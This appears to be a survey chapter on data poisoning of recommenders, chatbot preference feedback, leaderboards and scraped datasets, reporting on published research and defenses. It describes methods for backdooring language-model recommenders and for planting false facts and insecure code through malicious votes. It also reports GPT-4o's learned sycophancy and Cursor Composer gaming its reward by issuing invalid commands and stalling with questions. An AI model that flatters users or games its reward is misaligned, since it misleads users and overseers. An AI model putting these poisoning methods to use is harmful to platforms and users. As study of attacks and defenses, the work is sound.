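Some shops show a list headed "people who viewed this also viewed". The recommender behind the list may count how often two items appear in the same visit. An attacker can make fake visits that open a popular item, the anchor, and then the target.

Suppose a camera's page lists the five items most often viewed with it, and the fifth has 40 shared visits. An attacker who makes 41 visits to the camera and a certain tripod gets the tripod onto the list. A more popular anchor item than the camera would show the tripod to more people, but would also need more fake visits. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang, Gong and Cai treated this trade-off as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker divides a fixed number of visits among anchors to get the most exposure. Their comparison of attacks indicates that this one needs only the lists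 of recommended items, which the site displays.

The method depends on the recommender counting pairs directly. When Xie and colleagues tried it on five models that learn vectors, it did little better than random profiles.

### Choosing profiles by optimisation

Newer attacks search for the most damaging profiles. The attacker doesn't know the platform's model, so they train one of their own, called a substitute, on whatever data they can get. They then repeat four steps:

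1. **Train the substitute** on real data plus the current fake profiles.
2. **Measure the attack** by checking how highly the substitute ranks the target for real users.
3. **Adjust the profiles** in the direction that would raise that rank.
4. **Restore the limits**, so that each fake account has chosen a normal number of items and every entry is again a plain yes or no.

Written as mathematics, the attacker solves

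minimise over *F*: *L*(attack)(θ\*), where θ\* = the θ that minimises *L*(training)(θ; real data + *F*)

Here *F* is the set of fake profiles, θ is the substitute model's parameters, and a low attack loss means the target ranks highly. Fang and colleagues' attack on crowdsourced ratings had the same two levels.

Fake profiles tuned to a substitute model may work less well on the platform's actual model. Xie and colleagues measured this by designing profiles against a vector model called WRMF and testing them on WRMF and four other models. One of the four, BPR, learns which of two items a user prefers. The other three, LightGCN, SGL and SimGCL, pass information along the links between users and items.

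They also tried a remedy called SharpAP. Before each adjustment of the profiles, it slightly shifts the substitute model's parameters in the direction that most weakens the attack, then improves the profiles against the shifted model. Profiles that still work after the shift should depend less on details of the substitute. The table shows the percentage of MovieLens users with at least one target film in their top 20. RevAdv is an earlier optimised attack.

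| Target model | No attack | Fake co-visits | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14 | 6.41 | 7.43 | 7.83 |
| BPR | 2.94 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 4.34 |
| LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 6.42 |
| SGL | 1.71 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2.29 |
| SimGCL | 1.52 | 1.64 | 2.03 | 2.34 |

Poisoned data designed for one model also worked against the others, and SharpAP made the attack more effective on all five. Xie and colleagues report that SharpAP improves RevAdv by 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF, but their table shows gains of that size only over no attack. The gains over RevAdv are 30% and 5%. The attacker in these tests also had all the real users' data, which few outsiders would have.

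Unpopular items were harder to promote, whereas in the spam filter rare words were the easiest to poison. A rarely bought item has little genuine data to hold its vector in place, but Xie and colleagues suggest that the vector also starts further from most users, so it must move further before anyone sees the item.

### Promoting an item through another one

Poisoning 1% of a platform with a million users would take 10,000 fake accounts, and sceptics doubt that attackers could manage so many. IndirectAD is an attack designed to need fewer. Its fake profiles contain both the target item and a linking item that the target users would readily accept. The attack promotes the two together, so the target item benefits from the success of the linking item, which is easier to promote.

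The attacker finds a good link by trying one step of optimisation for each candidate and picking the item whose promotion improves most. Searching all 20,679 books took over three hours, but searching only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the effect.

Mao and colleagues tested IndirectAD on Amazon books and art supplies, games on Steam, and MovieLens-1M, using WRMF as the substitute model. The target models were WRMF and two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. They compared IndirectAD with an optimised attack from 2020 that promotes the chosen item directly. On the books data, no target user originally had the chosen item in their top 20. With WRMF as the target model and 0.1% fake users, the direct attack put the item in no target user's top 20, while IndirectAD put it in the top 20 for 1.14% of them. With 0.05% fake users, IndirectAD did so for 0.38%.

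These percentages correspond to very few people. All the results for books in the main comparison are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests a target group of about 1,050 users. If so, 1.14% is 12 people, reached with 10 fake accounts, and 0.38% is four people, reached with five. The results show that linking works where direct promotion fails, but a seller would gain little for the effort. Nobody has tested the attack on a large platform, where the results could be better or worse.

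The MovieLens result is weaker still. There, 0.05% meant one fake user, and the share of target users that WRMF showed the film to rose by 0.38 points, from 5.82% to 6.20%. But two measurements of the same model with no attack differed by more than that, 0.47 points.

The attack did best on a group of users with similar tastes. For a random third of users, the 0.1% attack on books reached 0.40% instead of 1.14%. Many sellers would want to target a particular group anyway. In *Spattack* (2026), Yan, Qiao and colleagues give the example of promoting health supplements to older people, and note that the attack is harder to notice if everyone else's recommendations stay the same. Their own attack is on a federated recommender, where users' devices train the model locally and send in changes to it. The attacker tampers with those changes directly, which NIST classes as model poisoning, so the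 results are weak evidence of what fake purchases could do.

### Adding written reviews

Many shops let customers write reviews to explain their ratings, and some recommenders learn from this text. In Yang and colleagues' RAGAN attack, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes a review for each fake rating. The model receives the product's picture and description, three real reviews as examples, and a style instruction, such as to write as a price-conscious shopper. A substitute recommender scores how well the fake profiles promote the target product, and a second network classifies profiles as real or fake. RAGAN uses both results to choose the ratings.

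RAGAN was tested against five recommenders, using Amazon data on musical instruments and car products and a sample of Yelp data. It did better than all ten rival attacks on the three recommenders that used only ratings. With 3% fake users, it got the target instrument into the top ten recommendations for 63.1% of users on the WRMF recommender, compared with 55.3% for R-Trojan, an earlier attack with reviews from the same group. On the LightGCN recommender, the figures were 25.7% and 18.6%.

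Those three models don't use review text, so any benefit from better writing must have come indirectly, through the attack's choice of ratings. The effect of the text is easier to see with DeepCoNN, a recommender that does use it. With 0.5% fake users, or about seven accounts, the attack put the target instrument in the top ten for 33.2% of users, compared with 12.2% for R-Trojan and none without an attack. The same caution about tiny datasets applies, because seven accounts are a lot for a product with 11 reviews.

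### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders use a language model to predict the next item in a user's history. The developer gives each item a short code and converts the history into a string of codes. The model then continues the string, and the system translates the most likely continuations back into items.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues attacked recommenders of this kind in *AlignPoison* (2026), mostly using the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They first added 1% fake histories, each made of random products with the target product at the end. On Amazon's industrial products, the share of top-ten lists that included the target rose by only 0.1 percentage points. When they put one chosen popular product just before the target in each fake history, the share rose by 43.3 points among users whose latest choice was the popular product.

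The model learns which item tends to follow which, so histories scattered over random items have little effect, while hundreds with the same last step teach it a rule. This rule is a backdoor that stays inactive until someone chooses the trigger product, which real customers do on their own. In one example, the trigger was a digital caliper and the target was a metal clamp. For a customer who had just chosen the caliper, the poisoned model ranked the clamp first, while the clean model didn't include it in its 50 suggestions.

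The full method also chooses the products that come before the trigger. It queries the recommender to find short histories after which the clean model already tends to suggest the trigger, and prefers histories made of commonly recommended products. The table shows how much AlignPoison and the best of four simpler methods increase top-ten appearances after the trigger, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Simpler method, 0.5% fake | AlignPoison, 0.5% fake | Simpler method, 1% fake | AlignPoison, 1% fake |
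|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 22.7 | 36.7 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Choosing the histories carefully helped more at 0.5% than at 1% for both kinds of product, and about equally at either rate for the videos. On office products at 1%, placing random products before the trigger worked nearly as well, so a simple attack may be enough. Recommendations for other users stayed about as accurate as before, apart from a small drop on the videos. Zhang and colleagues used public datasets and did not attack a deployed service. A real attacker would also need to query the recommender with arbitrary histories, although on the video data 100 queries worked almost as well as an unlimited number.

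A recommender's user can also be a language model. *The Like Trap* (2026) considers an AI agent that browses a social feed for a person and likes posts. The attacker controls only the content of their own posts, which they write to suit that person's biography and publish once. When the agent likes one, the feed shows it more posts of the same kind, so all further promotion comes from the agent's own genuine likes.

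### Coordinated playlists

Fans can use the same mechanism without fake accounts. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), Baumann and Mendler-Dünner studied fans who each add one agreed song to a playlist they already own. A recommender that extends playlists learns which songs tend to follow others, so the position of the new song matters.

They measured success by amplification:

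amplification = (increase in the share of playlists for which the model recommends the song) / (share of playlists the fans changed)

An amplification of 1 means that the song's share of recommendations matches its share of the training data. The researchers took a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed and retrained it on a million Spotify playlists from 2010 to 2017. When fans changed 0.02% of the playlists, adding the song at a random position achieved nothing, but placing it right after the least common song in each playlist gave an amplification of 23. The amplification peaked at about 25 when fans changed 0.025% of playlists, or roughly 250. The model then recommended the song for about 0.6% of other playlists, around 40 times as often as an average song with the same number of appearances.

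The placement works because nearly half of the songs in the data appear only once, so the model has almost no other evidence about what follows them. The dictionary attack affects rare words most for the same reason. Larger groups can also place the song just before a popular one, which gave an amplification of about 10 with 2% of the playlists.

Fans need to know which songs are rare, but they can estimate this from public play counts. A group with 1% of the playlists still got over 85% of the amplification that perfect information would have given, even though it used play counts from 2024 and the playlists were much older. The extra recommendations displaced songs at all levels of popularity, with no sign that the losses fell mainly on one rival artist.

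Baumann and Mendler-Dünner contrast this with shilling because the users are real and change their playlists only slightly. They acknowledge that one person with many playlists, or an already famous artist, could do the same. An operator could distinguish the person with many playlists from the fans only by the accounts, since the playlists might be identical.

### Detecting fake profiles

Early detectors looked for statistical oddities in single profiles, such as ratings far from each item's average. Later ones look for groups of accounts that behave alike, or start from a few suspicious actions and spread suspicion to connected users and items. *Catch the Black Sheep*, a 2015 method, does the latter, and two of the recent studies tested their attacks against it.

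Zhang and colleagues set the detector to flag 1% of honest users. It then caught between 0% and 1.2% of their fake users, about what flagging users at random would catch. Mao and colleagues used a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random fake user as more suspicious than a random real one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the detector's best score against IndirectAD was 0.22. They present this as a failure to detect the attack, which it is for an operator who uses the detector as designed. But a score that far below 0.5 also means that the detector usually rated the fakes as less suspicious than real users. Reversing the ranking would give 0.78, so the fake profiles have something in common that a better detector might find.

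They also tried a simple detector that scores profiles by how often their items occur together in the data. It reached 0.72 when every fake profile contained both the linking item and the target. When only 30% of them did, the profiles were harder to detect and the figure fell to 0.61, about the same as for the older attack. But the share of users reached also fell by nearly half, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

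RAGAN's evidence of stealth is weaker. Yang and colleagues plotted its fake profiles among real ones, using the internal representations of the same network the attack was trained to fool. They also showed that a language model rated RAGAN's reviews as more natural than R-Trojan's. Neither test shows how well an independent detector would detect the fakes.

False alarms are a problem here, as they were in the search for hijacked webmail accounts. If a platform with a million users has 500 fake accounts, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest users will flag about 20 of them for every fake account that exists.

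Real platforms also have defences that these experiments leave out. They can limit registrations from one device, look for bots and check whether purchases happen at a believable pace. Mao and colleagues say that they didn't test their attack against such checks. Adding ratings to a file is free, but real accounts need contact details, a history and sometimes paid orders, so offline tests are a poor guide to what an attack would cost.

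They usually omit later retraining too. A platform that retrains every week keeps adding honest data, which should dilute a fixed batch of fake profiles. IndirectAD offers a limited test of this, since its attack still worked when the attacker planned the profiles using half of the users and the target model trained on all of them. But retraining could also strengthen an attack if real customers buy the item because the poisoned recommender showed it to them.

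### Evidence from real platforms

Researchers have changed recommendations on live services. Mao and colleagues mention a 2013 study in which Xing and colleagues attacked YouTube, Google and Amazon using cross-site request forgery. In this technique, a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site, which adds fake clicks to the visitor's history there. The 2017 co-visitation study also included attacks on YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. The sites have had years to change since these experiments.

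Yang and colleagues write that Amazon, Sony and eBay have also reported attacks, but they take this from earlier papers and don't say what the attackers did or whether it worked. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner saw no sign that anyone had used strategies like theirs in playlists created up to 2017, which suggests that this kind of attack was rare.

Official cases are better documented, but they don't necessarily show data poisoning. In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged the musician Michael Smith with using bots to play AI-generated songs billions of times and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. Streaming services pay royalties according to plays, so the alleged scheme could make money without changing any recommendations. If Smith only wanted royalties, the scheme wasn't data poisoning, even if a recommender learned from the bots' plays.

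In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company Cure Encapsulations of paying for fake Amazon reviews of a weight-loss supplement. According to the complaint, the company's owner had said that the product needed an average of 4.3 stars to sell. Fake reviews raise that average directly, and shoppers see it whether or not a recommender learns from the ratings. To prove deception, the regulator didn't need to show that the reviews had changed Amazon's recommendations. Amazon could have tested for such a change by training its recommender twice, with and without the paid reviews, and comparing the results.

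## Chatbot feedback: thumbs-up votes and preference comparisons

Like a recommender, a chatbot has to suit people's tastes, and only the person who asked a question knows which answer they wanted. Developers therefore train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, and some use votes from ordinary users. In laboratory tests, malicious votes made a small language model write insecure code and pick invented facts in multiple-choice questions, but rarely made it state those facts in its own words.

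### How a vote on one answer changes others

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Preference tuning then adjusts it with people's judgements of its answers. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. In the first, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a second network, the reward model, which scores answers. Its training assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

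P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

where *r* is the score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73%. Each vote for B pulls the two scores closer together or pushes B further ahead.

In the second stage, the language model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version, called the reference model.

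A vote's effect can spread to other prompts at both stages. The reward model learns which features of an answer tend to please people, such as a friendly tone, and applies them to answers nobody has voted on. The language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it to be friendlier in one conversation tends to make it friendlier in others. Preference tuning depends on this spread because people can vote on only a tiny fraction of possible answers. It also lets a malicious vote affect users who never saw the original answer.

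Two newer methods don't use a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single answers marked good or bad, which suits thumbs-up buttons because users usually see one answer at a time.

### Assistants that learn from their users

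In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, saw a problem by April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

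OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' votes, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets the higher total once the votes make up more than a third of the weight. The real weights are not public, but OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the votes probably amplified the problem.

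The votes came from people who liked being agreed with, not from an attacker, so the GPT-4o incident was not data poisoning. It is still good evidence that votes can change a major chatbot's behaviour for everyone. It is weaker evidence about votes alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

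User feedback also helped the update pass its final test before release. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results were good, and OpenAI gave them more weight than the concerns of some expert testers, who felt the model was slightly off. Measuring whether users like a model's answers can't reveal whether it has learned to please them too much.

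The coding tool Cursor learns from its users more directly. Its Tab feature suggests what a programmer might type next. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on which suggestions people accept. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, a model that edits code on request.

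| Assistant | Feedback from users | How the developer uses it | How often the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Thumbs up or down | As one reward signal among several | Five major updates in about a year |
| Cursor Tab | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | As the main reward | Every 1.5 to 2 hours during training |
| Cursor Composer | Responses to the model's work | As reward signals combined over many users | As often as every five hours |

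Jain called Cursor's approach unusual, since most other providers used fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so a few fake accounts would hardly affect its average behaviour, but they might affect its behaviour in rare situations.

Jain's simplified example gives Tab a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so showing a suggestion is worthwhile if people accept it more than 25% of the time. Suppose Tab has shown 1,000 honest users a bad way of calling some obscure library, and 20% accepted it. An attacker who triggers and accepts the same suggestion another 67 times would lift the rate above 25%. If only 2% of honest users had accepted it, the attacker would need 307 false acceptances. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and the company tests new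 versions of Composer for significant regressions before release, but a flaw limited to one obscure library may not cause any.

Neither post discusses malicious users, but Jackson and colleagues describe Composer exploiting flaws in its reward. Training at first discarded examples containing an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Monitoring revealed the second problem when the model began editing less. Both problems affected the model broadly, which would make them easier to notice than a change in one kind of suggestion.

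Users also give feedback in their replies, which a developer can mine for praise and complaints. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real conversation in which a user got a chatbot to break its safety rules and then praised the answer. A developer who trained on that praise would teach the model to break those rules again, whether or not the user meant to influence training.

### Rewarding one of two likely answers

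Spammers write their own messages, but a chatbot writes the answers its users vote on, so a malicious voter can't simply submit a false answer and approve it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got around this by putting a true answer and a false one in the prompt and asking the model to choose between them at random. The attacker upvotes the false answer when it appears and downvotes the true one. Because the attacker also writes the prompt, this isn't quite label-only poisoning, but it requires only an ordinary user's access.

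Asking the model to repeat the false answer every time would work less well. Training on a thumbs-up increases the probability of the approved answer, which can't rise if the answer is already certain. If the answer almost never appears, its probability can rise a lot, but the attacker rarely gets the chance to approve it. In a simplified case with only two possible answers, each thumbs-up pushes the model towards the false answer in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of getting that answer.

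| Probability of the false answer | Chances to approve it in 100 tries | Push from each approval | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | About 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.01 | About 1 |

Voting against the true answer as well doubles each total, so an even split between true and false answers is still best. It was easy to get models close to an even split. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials, and the small open model Qwen 2.5-7B did so in 47%. Zephyr-7B, the main test model, included the false answer in 68% of its responses, sometimes with extra text.

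These votes only teach the model which answer to prefer after a strange request to choose at random. The attacker wants the model to give the false answer when someone asks a normal question. In a stronger version, the attacker ends the prompt with that question, so that training also links the question to the false answer.

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and 1,800 from a public collection of ordinary feedback. One target was an invented animal called a wag. Before training, the model picked the statement that wags exist over the statement that they don't in 5% of multiple-choice trials. The basic attack raised this to 51%, and adding the normal question raised it to 65%. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, which ordinary users can't do, the figure was 97%. The model's score on a short test of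 general knowledge barely changed, so an operator who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

In the paper's example, the multiple-choice test and the poisoned answer described different habits of the animal. This suggests that the model learned to accept that wags exist and did not just memorise a sentence.

These numbers look more impressive than they are because the test offered only two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. The basic attack therefore took Zephyr from almost always rejecting the animal to guessing, and only the stronger version made it favour the false statement. For comparison, direct access made the model give the false answer to 93% of open questions, which offered no options.

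### From multiple choice to free text

The same attack worked better on fake financial news, such as a sudden fall in the S&P 500 share index. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, Zephyr picked the false headline 80.7% of the time, up about 47 points from 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues say this high baseline suggests their results are conservative. But it also means that the model had no strong tendency to avoid the false headline, which may have made the attack easier.

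Hillel and colleagues then varied the amount of ordinary feedback. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. They suggest that the malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback does little to cancel their effect because it concerns other subjects.

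The attack mostly failed to plant facts when the model was asked open-ended questions. With datasets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model reverted to what it had learned before the attack. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. A poster for *LLM Hypnosis* reports similar figures for large amounts of training data, 11% for invented facts and 8% for fake news. An attack that takes 5,000 votes to produce a false answer one time in six is a much smaller threat than the multiple-choice results suggest.

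The results were different for insecure code, where the attacker wanted programs that fetch data from a financial website to skip the check that the site is genuine, which would let someone intercept the connection. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model skipped the check in 60% of the programs it wrote and chose the insecure option in 53% of multiple-choice questions. This is the paper's most worrying result, because programmers ask a model to write code rather than pick from options, and the insecure program appears to work normally.

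Hillel and colleagues think code was an easier target because the model could already write it both ways. The votes only had to change which way it usually wrote, whereas a fact about an invented animal was new to the model and contradicted what it had learned. The sycophancy episode fits this explanation, since GPT-4o could presumably flatter people before anyone rewarded it for that.

The attack was much weaker with DPO than with KTO. With DPO, the model picked the invented fact in only 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open answers. *LLM Hypnosis* calls this comparable to KTO, and its abstract claims that the effects persist under both methods, but 11% is much closer to the 5% before the attack than to the 51% or 65% with KTO. A developer using DPO would have much less to fear from this particular attack. The paper also hasn't had the scrutiny of a main conference.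 Bhagwat lists it as a poster at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### Flipping stored comparisons

In label-only poisoning, someone with access to a finished set of comparisons, such as a dishonest labelling firm, can reverse some of the choices while leaving the prompts and answers alone. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out which comparisons to reverse. They studied DPO on log-linear models, a simplified class in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes only the weights.

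In these models, reversing a comparison always changes the training signal by the same amount. Suppose the model already predicts that people will prefer the right answer with 90% probability. The correct label then pushes the model only 0.1 units further towards that answer, since it has little left to learn. The reversed label pushes it 0.9 units the other way, a difference of 1 unit. If the model is undecided, the two pushes are 0.5 units each, and the difference is again 1 unit. In symbols, reversing comparison *i* changes the gradient (the direction and size of the push) by

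β*v*(*i*)

where *v*(*i*) is the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers, and β is a setting that controls how strongly each comparison counts.

An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every reversal before training starts. FLIP, the attack that planted a backdoor with false image labels, had to imitate a whole training run to estimate that effect. The attacker picks a target model, calculates how strongly the honest data would push training away from it, and looks for the smallest set of reversals that adds up to an equal push in the opposite direction.

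Finding the best set of reversals is very hard in general, like finding coins that add up to an exact sum when each coin has hundreds of values. Yang, Xu and Lai give two methods for finding good sets. One uses lattice reduction, a technique from number theory, and the other picks reversals one at a time by how well they match what is still missing. Both had some success on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but their success depended on how its answers differed from each other.

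The attacker provably needs at least *G* / (2β) reversals, where *G* is the size of the honest data's total push away from the target. With β = 0.1 and *G* = 10, that is 50. An attacker who can make 50 reversals may still fail, because the dataset may not contain 50 comparisons that point in the right direction.

This minimum helps explain why ordinary feedback did so little to dilute the fake news. An attacker who wants to reverse a widely held preference, such as for polite answers, needs more reversals in a bigger dataset, because the honest data's total push normally grows with the number of comparisons. Comparisons about other subjects add little to that push. If nobody else votes on answers about wags, a provider could collect ten times as much feedback without making the wag attack much harder.

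An attacker who can only reverse stored comparisons can't exploit such gaps as easily as one who writes new prompts. If no stored comparison relates to wags, reversing comparisons can't teach a log-linear model that wags exist. Real language models share features between subjects, so reversing comparisons about other subjects could still affect what they say about wags.

Other researchers have let the attacker write the answers as well. In *PoisonBench* (2024), Fu, Sharma and colleagues tested attacks on preference data that made models mention a chosen name or behave worse when a trigger appeared. They found that larger models were not automatically more resistant. Hillel and colleagues point out that such attacks assume much more access than a chatbot user has.

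### Training without the most influential comparisons

A defender can also use the fixed effect of each reversal. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proposed a method called Trim-K in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The developer gives every comparison an impact score, β times the size of *v*(*i*), then removes the *K* comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest. The score is the same whichever answer the label favours, so an attacker can't lower it by reversing the label. A milder version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every comparison but gives less weight to those with high scores.

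Neither method tries to find the reversed labels. The developer needs no verified clean data, but must know an upper limit *K* on the number of reversals. The guarantee is that, whichever *K* or fewer comparisons the attacker reverses, the average push during training differs from the push on the full honest data by at most

(*Kδ* + *S*) / *N* + *Kδ* / (*N* − *K*)

where *N* is the number of comparisons, *S* is the sum of the *K* highest scores and *δ* is the highest score left after trimming. The first term covers the honest information lost by trimming, and the second covers reversals that survive it.

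Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and allows for 200 reversals. The top 200 scores average 0.15, and the next highest is 0.05. Without a defense, 200 reversals could shift the average push by at most 0.15 × 200 / 10,000 = 0.003. After trimming, the surviving reversals can shift it by only about 0.001, but the formula adds 0.004 for the honest data lost to trimming, for a total of 0.005.

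The guaranteed limit is therefore worse than the limit without a defense, *S* / *N*. This isn't specific to the numbers in this example, because *S* / *N* is already part of the first term in the formula. Trim-K can still help, because the loss from trimming is often smaller than the formula allows, and the paper also gives a tighter limit that uses the actual loss. But a developer can't tell from the simple formula alone whether trimming is worthwhile.

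The proof that this also keeps the final model close to the one honest data would produce assumes a log-linear model and training that stays near its starting point. Yang, Xu and Lai ran only preliminary tests on small models outside the log-linear class, so it is unclear how well the method would protect a full-size language model. In their main experiments, on three public datasets, removing comparisons helped most when the attacker had reversed influential ones. An attacker who knows about the defense could reverse less influential comparisons, but each reversal would then have less effect.

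### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings with the same kind of formula that reward models use, on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Suppose a model has won half of 5,000 comparisons against opponents with equal ratings. If its developer's friends add 100 false wins, its rating rises by about 7 points. If they add 1,000, it rises by about 58. A 7-point gain can change the order of leading models when only a few points separate them.

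The visitor doesn't know which models wrote the answers until after voting, but this is weak protection. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues identified the model behind an answer with over 95% accuracy. They estimated from an offline simulation that an attacker could change the ranking with about a thousand votes.

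A vote rigger also has to wait for the right model to come up, which happens in about 1% of comparisons according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), by Min and colleagues. The paper describes how an attacker can avoid the wait by rigging the other comparisons too. Because all the ratings are linked, a false loss for a close rival can help the attacker's favourite even when the favourite isn't in the comparison. In simulations using about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes moved a model up the ranking.

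Someone who casts false votes only to promote a model on the leaderboard isn't poisoning data, because the votes change the ranking without training a model. However, the site's operators have released some of the votes to researchers, and a developer who tunes a model on them would also train it on any false ones. False votes can also mislead a developer who uses the leaderboard to decide which version to release, even if no model is trained on them.

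### Small models, high poisoning rates and filtering

The experiments on malicious votes used models with about 7 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial chatbots. The GPT-5 test shows that a large model will give the false answer for an attacker to upvote, but nobody trained GPT-5 on the resulting votes. A larger model might be harder to poison because it has learned more facts that contradict the false one, or easier because it learns more from each example. *PoisonBench* gives some reason to doubt that size protects a model, although its attackers had more control.

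A 10% poisoning rate also sounds unrealistic for a service with millions of users. If a provider trained on 10 million votes, the attacker would have to cast a million of them. The fake-news result suggests that the rate may matter little when nobody else votes on the same subject, but that evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and at most 10,000 ordinary examples. A test with a million ordinary votes and open questions would be much more informative. The insecure-code attack would be a good one to test, since it already works in free text.

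Providers can also filter the votes. The prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* are easy to recognise, because a normal user rarely writes out two answers and asks the model to pick one at random. Providers could probably stop the published attack by discarding votes on answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt, but they would lose some honest votes on tasks such as proofreading. This filter would not stop an attacker who asks ordinary programming questions and approves only the insecure answers, although that attacker would get fewer chances to vote for what they want.

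Aggregation protects chatbots less than it protects crowdsourced labels. A company can ask five workers about the same photograph, but usually only one user sees a given chatbot answer, so there is no majority to overrule a false vote. The provider can limit how much each account contributes, which forces the attacker to use Sybil accounts. It can also have its own annotators judge a sample of the answers that users approved, and run a security scanner on any code in them. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI similarly promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when users' votes look good.

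## Scraped pages, shared threat feeds and other third-party data

A developer who scrapes the web rarely knows who wrote the pages and can't penalize them for planting bad data. An antivirus company that trains on files uploaded by strangers has the same problem. By contrast, a chatbot provider can close an account that casts false votes, and a crowdsourcing company can refuse to pay a dishonest worker. Planting data in web pages or uploaded files can be cheap, and a bigger dataset offers little or no protection against some attacks.

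### Pictures that change after someone lists them

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and may infringe copyright. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that a picture can change between the day the maintainer lists it and the day a user downloads it. They call attacks that exploit this gap split-view poisoning.

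When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, an attacker can buy the name and serve new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of about 400 million and 700 million captioned pictures. That is about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its pictures were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

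The attacker can't edit the captions, but can read them to choose which domains to buy. To test this, the researchers picked ten unrelated pictures and gave each a false label, such as "apple". In their own copy of LAION-400M, they swapped each picture into 1,000 entries whose captions contained its false label. They then trained a model that matches pictures to text. The model gave about six of the ten pictures the false label, although each attack changed only 0.00025% of the dataset. In a second test, an image generator's safety filter wrongly blocked about nine of ten harmless pictures. In both tests, each attack controlled how the model classified a single picture it had seen 1,000 times, which is easier than controlling a whole category. The attacks also weren't clean-label poisoning, because the old captions didn't match the new pictures.

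Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In one older dataset, the only match was a domain squatter showing advertisements, and they found nothing malicious among the LAION-400M domains they checked. But when they bought some lapsed domains and returned only error messages, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

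### Edits timed for a snapshot

Other datasets come from sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism there within minutes, so an attacker who edits at a random time will probably fail. But Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and instead publishes a full copy, or snapshot, twice a month. A bad edit that is on the page when Wikipedia copies it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor undoes the change a minute later.

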